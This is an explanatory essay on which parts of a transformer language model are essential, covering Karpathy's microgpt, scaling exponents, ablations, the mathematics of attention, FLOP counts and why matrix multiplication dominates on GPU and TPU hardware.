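# Why Transformer Language Models Are Built from Matrix Multiplications, and Which of Their Parts Are Essential

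## When is a part of a language model essential?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Most of its computation consists of matrix multiplications, in which each output number is a weighted sum of input numbers. A few other parts sit between the multiplications. Attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. Activation functions apply a simple non-linear function to each number. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation rescales the numbers to a standard size. Engineers have altered or replaced nearly every part since 2017. For many parts, it remains unclear whether the model needs them or whether they only reduce the computation required for training.

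*microgpt* (2026), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, tries to reduce the design to its minimum. It uses about 200 lines of plain Python and no outside libraries to train a very small transformer and then generate text from it. The comment at the top calls the file the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." Whether that is true depends on what counts as efficiency and on what Karpathy left in.

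### From text to a score

Microgpt learns from a list of about 32,000 first names and produces new ones, such as "kamon" and "karia". Its tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts, are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. Production models use longer chunks of text and have around 100,000 different tokens. Microgpt turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, here 16), passes the vectors through its layers and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The numbers in its matrices are its parameters. Microgpt has 4,192, GPT-2 had 1.6 billion, and the largest current models have hundreds of billions.

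The parameters start out random, and pretraining adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeats the same steps many times. The model predicts each next token in a body of text. The training program then computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and an optimiser nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error.

The error at each position, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. It is measured in nats. The loss is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gave it a probability of one half. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. Blind guessing among 27 tokens gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3 nats, and Karpathy's model gets down to about 2.37 over 1,000 training steps. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Since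 e^2.37 is about 10.7, the trained model is roughly as uncertain as if it had to pick among 11 equally likely tokens, down from 27 at the start of training.

Interpreting a loss requires knowing which text and tokens it was measured on. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web pages with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Guessing uniformly among those tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and the paper's benchmark of 5.3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 200. That benchmark is higher than microgpt's loss because the test is much harder, not because the models are worse.

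Small differences in loss on a fixed test can matter a great deal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's record. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76. The test text was OpenAI's own code, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, so the figures do not carry over to web pages or names. Still, a change to a model that raises its loss by a few hundredths of a nat is not obviously negligible. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in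 which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. A part could in principle matter in that stage without affecting the pretraining loss.

Training compute is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. A common rule is that training takes 6*ND* FLOPs, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. This counts about two FLOPs per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four more to compute the gradients. With about seven predictions per name, microgpt's whole training run takes less than 200 million FLOPs. The budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly fourteen orders of magnitude more.

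### What microgpt keeps

Karpathy wrote microgpt by simplifying GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a commentary on the program's revision history, lists the changes. Microgpt replaces GELU, a smoother activation function, with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. It also replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation, and removes the biases (constant offsets). GPT-2 used a single table of vectors for both reading and predicting tokens, while microgpt uses two, which simplifies the code but adds 432 parameters.

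The code still has several features whose necessity researchers dispute. It normalises the vector at the start, before attention and before the feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. It has two skip connections and a learned vector for each position in the name. Its optimiser is Adam, which keeps running averages of every parameter's gradients and uses them to set the size of each step.

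Karpathy keeps normalisation, skip connections and Adam because they help with training. Normalisation stops the numbers from growing or shrinking as they pass through the network. Skip connections let gradients flow back through it and make deeper models trainable, though this matters little for microgpt, which has only one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. He says plain gradient descent would also work, but Adam is a smarter method. None of these reasons implies that a trained model needs the part to make the same predictions.

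The order in which Karpathy built the program also doesn't settle which parts are essential. He published six successive versions, beginning with a table that counts pairs of letters. One step adds position vectors, attention, normalisation and skip connections together, so comparing versions can't separate their contributions. The final step adds only Adam, and the version before it is already a full GPT.

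The "efficiency" he refers to has to include the other position schemes, other activation functions, far larger batches of text and much more careful optimiser settings that production models use. He thinks these leave the core algorithm unchanged, but acknowledges that they are also "what makes it actually work at scale".

### Five ways in which a part can matter

In the strictest sense, a part is essential if, without it, no setting of the parameters would let the model represent the function that the task requires. For example, a model that could not pass information between tokens could not learn to end a letter with the name that opened it, however long it trained. In microgpt, as Karpathy stresses, only attention passes information between tokens. Without attention, each prediction would depend only on the current token and its position. Some way of passing information between tokens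 is therefore essential, but it need not be attention, since a different layer might carry the same information.

A network may also be able to represent a function that gradient descent never finds. Suppose, in another invented example, that a 60-layer model without skip connections stalls at a loss of 7 nats from every random start, yet reaches 3 nats once an engineer copies in suitable parameters. Skip connections would then be essential for training but not for representation. Claims of this kind are hard to establish, since a training run may fail only because the experimenter chose poor settings. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, a simpler optimiser than Adam, at batch sizes above 128, but they also cite work in which the right settings left only a very small gap between the two optimisers.

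Then there is the rate at which a model improves with more computation. Loss tends to follow a power law,

L = E + A · C^(−α),

where *C* is the training computation in FLOPs, *E* the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor (text is never fully predictable), *A* a constant and α the scaling exponent. A part that changes α is worth more the larger the model: it might, say, halve the necessary computation at 10^18 FLOPs and cut it twentyfold at 10^22.

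Gundlach and colleagues fitted this curve to three designs. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for a transformer with older choices of activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. It was 0.067 for an LSTM, the dominant kind of language model before the transformer, which reads text strictly one token at a time. Halving the part of the loss above *E* takes 2^(1/α) times the computation, or about 1,700 times for the modern transformer, 2,400 for the older one and 31,000 for the LSTM. The largest of these models had 29 million parameters, so applying the exponents to large models is extrapolation.

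Many parts probably save only a constant factor of computation. For example, a hypothetical activation function might reach any given loss with 20 per cent fewer FLOPs in both small and large models. This would lower *A* without changing α.

Finally, a part may save only time or memory on particular hardware. FlashAttention, for example, cuts running time by moving less data around the chip, but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. In a smaller example, a reader, chanjoongx, reported under Karpathy's microgpt code that the same mathematics runs about 250 times faster with NumPy, a standard library for arithmetic on whole arrays. A graphics processor was slower than NumPy because the matrices are only 16 numbers wide, so starting each operation takes longer than the operation itself.

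"Just efficiency" describes savings in time and constant factors well enough, but it is a poor description of a better exponent, because its effect grows with compute. Nobody would notice the difference at 10^8 FLOPs, while at 10^22 it can determine whether anyone can afford to train the model.

### Testing a part by removing it

The usual test is an ablation: an experimenter removes or changes one part, trains the altered model from scratch and measures the effect. (Cutting a part out of a finished model is a different test. It shows what the existing parameters depend on, and says little about what a model could have learned without the part.)

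Ablations are easy to misread because removing a part also makes the model smaller. A hypothetical model has 12 blocks, each with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, and a width of 1,000, meaning that each token's vector holds 1,000 numbers. It has microgpt's proportions, so each feed-forward layer has 8 million parameters and each attention layer has 4 million. Removing every feed-forward layer raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.4 nats. Perhaps feed-forward layers do something that attention cannot, but the removal also took away two-thirds of the model's parameters, nearly as large a share of its FLOPs and half of its depth, and any of these might account for the rise.

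A matched comparison tries to rule such explanations out by giving both models the same number of parameters, the same FLOPs or the same depth. The experimenter can return the missing parameters in several ways:

| Invented model | Layers in sequence | Width | Parameters | FLOPs for comparing tokens (full model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 24 | 1,000 | 144 million | 1 |
| No feed-forward layers | 12 | 1,000 | 48 million | 1 |
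| The same, made deeper | 36 | 1,000 | 144 million | 3 |
| The same, made wider | 12 | 1,732 | 144 million | 1.7 |
| The same, deeper and wider | 24 | 1,225 | 144 million | 2.4 |

The last column is included because attention layers use FLOPs to compare tokens with one another, in addition to the FLOPs their parameters account for. All three enlarged models match the full model in parameters, but only the last also matches it in depth, and none matches it in every quantity. An experimenter who wants feed-forward layers to look dispensable could choose the most favorable row, so readers can conclude little from a result of this kind until they know which quantity the experimenter held equal.

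One way around the problem is to measure how much computation the part saves. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an innovation cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate this gain for improvements that developers add after training. They look for a smaller model that, with the improvement, outperforms a larger model without it. If the larger model took five times as much computation to train, the gain is at least five.

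Gundlach and colleagues turn this single number into a function, *f*(*C*), defined so that training the new way with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOPs matches training the old way with *C*. When both ways follow power laws with the same *E*, *f* grows as *C*^(1 − α_old/α_new), which is constant if the two exponents are equal. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, *f* grows as *C*^0.28, so every tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles the gain. The gain they measured also grows with scale, from 7.9 times at a loss 3.4 nats above *E* to 29 times at 2.5 nats above *E*. A reported gain is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

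Multiplying the gains from separate ablations does not reliably give the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the four newer choices in their modern transformer one at a time, the individual gains implied a combined factor of 3.55. Reverting all four together gave a factor of only 1.33 when estimated from fitted power laws, or 2.7 when read from individual training curves. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. An ablation that puts one old part into a new design can therefore exaggerate how much the newer part contributed.

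The measure can also miss parts that are essential in the stricter senses. If a model without some part levels off above the chosen loss, no amount of computation will bring it down to that loss, and the gain has no finite value. For their ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues set the threshold at 5.3 nats because that was the lowest loss that every altered model reached. This is a reasonable way to compare savings, but if removing a part kept the model from ever getting below 5.0 nats, that part would appear to save only a little computation.

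## What does a transformer compute to predict the next token?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a model for translating sentences. An encoder processed the source sentence, and a decoder produced the translation one token at a time. Language models keep only the decoder. Its details have changed a good deal since 2017, but attention layers still alternate with feed-forward layers, and the model still adds each layer's output to that layer's input.

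For example, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder with about 1.2 billion parameters as the baseline for comparing designs. It has a width of 2,048 and 24 blocks, each with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Its vocabulary has 65,664 tokens, and its context, the longest text it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call its combination of parts the community standard and name Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral as model families that use it.

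### From tokens to vectors

The model's first matrix, E, has one row of 2,048 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the program looks up the row for each token in the text. Mathematically, this lookup is a matrix multiplication. Token number 500 corresponds to a one-hot vector, with a one in position 500 and zeros in the other 65,663 positions, and multiplying that vector by E gives row 500. Nearly all the products would be zero, so programs read the row from memory instead.

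For a full context, the lookup gives a matrix X with 1,024 rows, one per token, and 2,048 columns. Every later layer reads X, computes a change and adds it to X. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls X the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it.

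Before each layer, the model normalises every row *x* of X:

u = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here *d* is the width, *g* is a list of learned scaling factors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Doubling *x* leaves *u* unchanged, so a layer receives the direction of each token's vector but not its length. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition instead of before each layer.

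### How attention combines tokens

Write U for the matrix of normalised rows. Attention starts with three multiplications:

Q = U W_Q, K = U W_K, V = U W_V

Each token thereby gets a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to determine how much information to take from each of their values. Zhao and colleagues' model divides the 2,048 numbers of each query among 32 heads, which are small attention calculations that run in parallel on 64 numbers each. It has only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads, so W_K and W_V have 512 columns each. Sharing saves memory when the model generates text, because the program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. It reduces the amount stored per token from 98,304 numbers to 24,576.

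Each head then compares every query with every key:

S = QKᵀ / √d_h

where *d_h* is the head width, 64. S has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of query *i* and key *j* (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), divided by 8. Models of this kind first rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the scores also reflect how far apart two tokens are.

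The division keeps the scores from growing with the head width. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d_h*. For a width of 64, a typical score would be around 8 or −8. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token that scored 8 higher than another would get e⁸, or about 3,000, times its weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that weights this extreme leave gradients too small to learn from.

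A causal mask then sets every score with *j* > *i* to −∞, which stops information from flowing to a token from later ones. Thanks to the mask, the model can train on all 1,024 next-token predictions in one pass without access to the answers. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights:

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)

The masked entries become zero, and the rest are positive and sum to one. Multiplying A by the values V gives the head's output, AV, which contains a weighted average of value vectors for each token. The program puts the outputs of the 32 heads side by side, which makes 2,048 numbers per token again. It then multiplies them by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to X.

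### An attention step by hand

In a small example, three tokens have the two-number vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The example uses one head and no normalisation or rotation. W_Q and W_K are identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so each token's query and key equal its vector. W_V swaps the two coordinates, so the values are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

The third token's query is (1, 1). Its dot products with the three keys are 1, 1 and 2, and dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. The exponentials are 2.03, 2.03 and 4.11, which add up to 8.17. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and the output is

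0.25 · (0, 1) + 0.25 · (1, 0) + 0.50 · (1, 1) = (0.75, 0.75).

The mask leaves fewer tokens for the other two rows:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Token 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Token 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | (0.75, 0.75) |

Swapping the first two tokens would not change the third token's output, because this calculation does not depend on their order. The real model rotates its queries and keys to make the output depend on order.

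Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* that a head's output, before the output matrix is applied, always lies in the convex hull of the available values, the region filled by their weighted averages. For the third token in the example, this region is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so no choice of queries and keys could make the head output (2, 2).

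### The feed-forward layer and the prediction

The feed-forward layer normalises X again and then transforms each token's vector separately, using the same matrices for every token. In the original transformer it had two matrices with a ReLU between them. Most current models use SwiGLU, a version with three matrices that Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

FFN(u) = (SiLU(u W_gate) ⊙ u W_up) W_down

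W_gate and W_up each turn the 2,048 numbers into 5,632, and W_down turns the combined result back into 2,048. The activation function, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, SiLU(4) is 3.93 and SiLU(−4) is −0.07. The gate branch therefore controls how much of each number in the other branch gets through. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated design, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

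The third matrix is also the reason for the odd-looking width of 5,632. In the original design, the feed-forward layer was four times as wide as the model, which would be 8,192 here. When Shazeer compared gated layers with the older kind, he cut the gated layers to two-thirds of that width so that both kinds had the same number of parameters. Two-thirds of 8,192 is about 5,461, slightly less than the 5,632 that Zhao and colleagues used.

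After 24 blocks, the model normalises X one last time and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives 65,664 scores, called logits, for each position. A final softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where *z_t* is the logit of token *t*. The parameter total that Zhao and colleagues report, 1.217 billion, fits a model that uses E for both reading and predicting tokens, as the original transformer did. Each logit is then the dot product of the final vector with that token's row of E. To generate text, the program needs only the last position's probabilities. It picks a token from them, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

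Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which has no blocks and multiplies a token's embedding directly by the unembedding matrix. At best it can learn how often each token follows another. Karpathy's first version of microgpt did the same by counting pairs of letters.

### Counting the parameters and FLOPs

Each block has seven multiplications by weight matrices. It has two more, queries times keys and attention weights times values, in which both matrices are computed from the text. As in the 6*ND* rule, multiplying by a weight matrix takes two FLOPs per weight per token.

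| Multiplication | Shapes for 1,024 tokens | Weights (millions) | FLOPs per token (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | (1,024 × 2,048) · (2,048 × 2,048) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Keys | (1,024 × 2,048) · (2,048 × 512) | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Values | (1,024 × 2,048) · (2,048 × 512) | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Scores, for each of 32 heads | (1,024 × 64) · (64 × 1,024) | 0 | 4.2 in total |
| Weighted averages, for each of 32 heads | (1,024 × 1,024) · (1,024 × 64) | 0 | 4.2 in total |
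| Attention output | (1,024 × 2,048) · (2,048 × 2,048) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Feed-forward gate | (1,024 × 2,048) · (2,048 × 5,632) | 11.5 | 23.1 |
| Feed-forward up | (1,024 × 2,048) · (2,048 × 5,632) | 11.5 | 23.1 |
| Feed-forward down | (1,024 × 5,632) · (5,632 × 2,048) | 11.5 | 23.1 |
| Whole block | | 45.1 | 98.6 |

The feed-forward layer holds 77 per cent of the block's weights. If every query head had its own keys and values, the share would fall to 67 per cent, close to the two-thirds that Ndubuaku and colleagues give for modern decoders in general. The 24 blocks have 1.08 billion weights in total, and E adds 134 million. Unembedding takes 269 million FLOPs per token, nearly as many as three blocks. Including this step, a full prediction takes about 2.6 billion FLOPs.

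The two products that involve no weights take 8.5 per cent of a block's FLOPs if the program computes all 1,024 × 1,024 scores and then discards the masked half. Zhao and colleagues' formula counts half as many FLOPs for these products, which is about what remains if the program skips the masked pairs.

This share grows with the length of the text, because each query is compared with more keys. In Zhao and colleagues' design, the two products would take as much computation as the seven weight multiplications at a context of about 11,000 tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts this point at eight times the model's width, or about 16,000 tokens for a model this wide, but it assumes wider feed-forward layers and no sharing of keys and values.

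Training takes about three times as many FLOPs, or 7.9 billion per token for this model. The 6*ND* rule gives 7.3 billion because it leaves out the matrix products that don't involve weights. Zhao and colleagues trained on 23 billion tokens, so one run took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, roughly a seventieth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues considered typical of notable models in 2023.

Everything else in a block needs far fewer FLOPs. For each token, the softmaxes handle at most 32,768 scores, the activation function 5,632 numbers and the two normalisations 4,096. Even at ten FLOPs per number, these operations would add less than half a per cent to the block's total. They can take a larger share of the running time, though, because the hardware is much faster at matrix multiplication.

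### Why a stack of matrices isn't enough

These cheap steps are the reason for having more than one layer. Multiplying a vector by one matrix and then another gives the same result as multiplying it once by their product:

((xA)B)C = x(ABC)

A skip connection doesn't prevent the collapse, since x + xW = x(I + W), where I is the identity matrix. Removing the gate and the activation function from a feed-forward layer would leave only W_up and W_down. Those two matrices have 23 million weights, but their product is a single 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with 4.2 million, which could replace both without changing the layer's output.

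A whole model of 24 blocks would also reduce to a single linear map from the input tokens to the logits if it had no normalisation, gates or activation functions and its attention weights were the same for every text. Each token would then add a fixed amount to each logit, whatever the other tokens were.

A linear model can't represent how some words change the effect of others. For example, a model that scores how favourable a review is from the words "good", "bad" and "not" should give "good" and "not bad" positive scores, and "bad" and "not good" negative ones. In a linear model, "not" adds the same number to the score whichever word it goes with. That number would have to be negative to make "not good" negative and positive to make "not bad" positive, so no setting of the parameters works. Multiplication solves the problem if "good" is 1, "bad" is −1, and "not" multiplies the score by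 −1.

Some non-linear step is therefore essential in the strictest sense, because without one the model can't represent the task, however large it is. A transformer has several non-linear steps, and we can't tell from this argument which one it needs.

### Attention is linear once its weights are fixed

Attention looks like the most complicated part of the model, but most of it is linear. For a single head, the change that attention makes to token *i* is

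o_i = Σ_j A_ij u_j W_V W_O

where W_O now stands for the 64 rows of the output matrix that belong to this head. If the attention weights A_ij are held fixed, this is a sum of vectors multiplied by constant matrices. Ndubuaku and colleagues state the result formally: for any fixed attention weights, the layer's output is a linear function of its normalised inputs.

The three-token example shows the difference when the first token's vector triples from (1, 0) to (3, 0). If the third token's weights are frozen at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the first token's contribution triples too, and the third token's output moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.75, 1.25). If the weights are free to change, the first token's key matches the query much better, so its weight rises to 0.58 and the output becomes (0.42, 2.01).

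The remaining sources of non-linearity in the model are few:

| Step | Why it is non-linear | What to freeze to make it linear |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides a vector by its own size | The size |
| Scores | Multiply queries by keys, both of which depend on the text | The attention weights |
| Softmax over tokens | Exponentiates and divides | The attention weights |
| Weighted average | Multiplies the weights by values that depend on the same text | The attention weights |
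| Activation function | SiLU bends a straight line | The gate's output |
| Gating | Multiplies two transformations of the same vector | The gate's output |
| Softmax over the vocabulary | Exponentiates and divides | Nothing inside the model, since this step only turns logits into probabilities |

Some of these steps would be non-linear even without the activation function or softmax that people usually credit for it. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* includes a "bilinear" feed-forward layer with no activation function. The layer multiplies two branches together, so doubling its input quadruples its output. Likewise, if attention had no softmax, doubling its input would multiply its output by eight. Mixture-of-experts models add another non-linear step, in which each block chooses a few of its many parallel feed-forward layers for each token.

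Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, checked the list of non-linear steps on real models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given text, Golden held fixed the sizes used in normalisation, the attention weights and the non-linear factor in the feed-forward layer, then computed one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The reconstruction would have failed if the list had missed a non-linear step.

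Golden's matrices work only for the text they were computed from, and even a slightly different text requires new ones, so the models aren't linear in any useful general sense. The non-linear steps determine which matrices apply to each text, and the rest of the computation is multiplication by those matrices.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the same fact to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. They froze the attention weights and normalisation sizes and replaced the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable substitute, so that they could trace each part's influence on later parts as a sum.

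Within a single token, attention adds almost no non-linearity. Ndubuaku and colleagues analyse a text of one token in a model without feed-forward layers. The softmax has only one score, so the attention weight is always 1, and the only quantity in each layer that depends on the input is the size that normalisation divides by. A stack of 24 such layers therefore applies fixed matrices adjusted by 24 scaling factors, however wide the model is. Any other non-linearity in the model has to come from interactions between tokens.

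### What a head matches and what it copies

The formula for a head's output has W_V and W_O next to each other, and the formula for its scores does the same with W_Q and W_K:

S_ij = u_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) u_jᵀ / √d_h

Elhage and colleagues use this to divide each head into two matrices that can be studied separately. The matching matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines which tokens the head takes information from. The content matrix, W_V W_O, determines what information it takes and how that changes the receiving token. In the three-token example, which leaves out W_O, the matching matrix is the identity, so tokens with similar vectors score highly, and the content matrix swaps the coordinates.

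The heads don't interact within a layer either. Putting their outputs side by side and multiplying by the full output matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own 64 rows of that matrix and adding the 32 results.

Programs never form these combined matrices. For one head, W_Q and W_K have 2,048 × 64 numbers each, or 262,144 together, while their product has 4.2 million. Storing a matching matrix and a content matrix for all 32 heads would take 268 million numbers per block, compared with the 10.5 million weights that attention has now. Elhage and colleagues call this "horribly inefficient". The extra numbers would add no information, because every product passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that with rotated queries and keys, a head has no single matching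 matrix, because the match also depends on the tokens' positions.

Kamath and colleagues also show that the split helps explain what a trained model does. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". With the attention weights frozen, they could trace the information to the earlier "Sally", but could not explain why the heads picked out that token. Using the matching matrices, they found that part of the match came from a pattern in the vector for "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed this pattern from the keys of the relevant heads and left the values alone, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

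The split also restricts what one head can learn. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that helps complete the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its matching matrix leads both "in" and "at" to take information from "keep", and its content matrix makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever that happens. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". They found many such errors in small models with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, but thought such heads probably still helped the model overall.

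## Why is almost all of the work matrix multiplication?

Matrix multiplications account for more than 99 per cent of the FLOPs in Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model. This is partly because chips can do more arithmetic per hour in matrix multiplications than in other operations, so designers who want the most computation use them.

### Reusing each number

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and fetching is often the slower step. Each second, NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOPs but move only 3.35 trillion bytes to or from its main memory, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Its arithmetic units sit idle part of the time unless it does at least about 300 FLOPs for every byte it moves.

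An operation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs it does per byte moved. If this is below the chip's threshold, the operation is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic wouldn't speed it up. An operation above the threshold is compute-bound.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices produces *n*² outputs, each of which takes *n* multiplications and about *n* additions. That makes 2*n*³ FLOPs. The chip reads 2*n*² numbers and writes *n*², and each takes two bytes, so the intensity is

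2n³ / (2 · 3n²) = n / 3.

Each input number takes part in *n* multiplications, so larger matrices reuse each number more. Adding two matrices moves the same 3*n*² numbers but takes only *n*² FLOPs, so its intensity is 1/6 however large the matrices are. For *n* = 2,048, the shortest possible times on an H100 are:

| | Multiplying two matrices | Adding two matrices |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 17.2 billion | 4.2 million |
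| Data moved | 25 MB | 25 MB |
| FLOPs per byte | 683 | 0.17 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 17.4 µs | under 0.1 µs |
| Time to move the data | 7.5 µs | 7.5 µs |

A skip connection is an addition of this kind. It needs only 1/4,096 as many FLOPs as the multiplication but takes at least 43 per cent as long if the program runs it as a separate step.

When a transformer multiplies tokens by a weight matrix, the chip fetches the weights once and uses them for every token. If there are few tokens compared with the matrix's dimensions, the intensity in FLOPs per byte roughly equals the number of tokens, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to become compute-bound. With a full context of 1,024 tokens, multiplying by the last feed-forward matrix in Zhao and colleagues' model has an intensity of about 609 FLOPs per byte.

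### Chips built for matrices

Matrix multiplication uses each input many times, so manufacturers can devote much of a chip to arithmetic without running out of data to supply it. *How to Think About TPUs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the matrix unit in Google's TPUs as a grid of 128 × 128 cells. Each cell holds one weight, multiplies it by the number passing through, adds the product to a running sum from the neighbouring cell and passes the sum on. The partial sums never go back to memory. The TPU v6e's larger 256 × 256 grid does four times as much arithmetic per cycle but takes in only twice as many numbers along its edge.

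The matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs are called tensor cores. For its Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion FLOPs per second for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 130 trillion for 32-bit arithmetic, a ratio of about 31 to 1. Some of this gap comes from the lower precision of the 16-bit numbers.

GPUs are much slower still at computing exponentials, which a softmax needs for every score. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 148 processors in NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation before Rubin, can do 8,192 matrix FLOPs per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. Each processor in the earlier H100 did half as many matrix FLOPs per cycle and the same number of exponentials.

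### Few FLOPs, but much of the time

The first careful measurements of this imbalance in transformers come from Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*. They timed the training of one layer of BERT-large, a text-reading transformer with a width of 1,024, on NVIDIA's V100 GPUs using the standard PyTorch software:

| Kind of operation | Share of FLOPs | Share of running time |
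|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Softmax and normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-wise steps, such as activation functions and skip connections | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Per FLOP, softmax and normalisation took about 250 times as long as matrix multiplication. Most of that time went on moving data, because PyTorch ran each step as a separate program, or kernel, that read its inputs from main memory and wrote its results back. Ivanov and colleagues fused neighbouring steps into single kernels and arranged the data better in memory, which made training the layer 1.3 times as fast without changing the mathematics.

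FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to attention. The scores are the main problem because a layer with 32 heads has 2.1 billion of them at 8,192 tokens, or 4.3 GB at two bytes each. An unfused program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values. FlashAttention splits the work into tiles small enough to fit in the chip's fast local memory, so it never writes the full table of scores to main memory.

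The difficulty is that a softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which a program working on one tile doesn't yet know. FlashAttention keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far, *m*, the sum of exponentials, *ℓ*, and the unnormalised output, *o*. When a tile with scores *s_j* and values *v_j* arrives, it computes

m′ = max(m, max_j s_j)
ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′)
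o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ_j e^(s_j − m′) v_j

and at the end of the row it divides *o* by *ℓ*. In the three-token example from the previous section, the third token's scores were 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. If the first tile holds two tokens, then after it *m* is 0.71, *ℓ* is 2 and *o* is (1, 1). The third token raises *m* to 1.41, so the program multiplies the old sums by e^(−0.71), or 0.49, before adding the new terms. This gives *ℓ* = 1.99 and *o* = (1.49, 1.49), and dividing gives (0.75, 0.75), as before.

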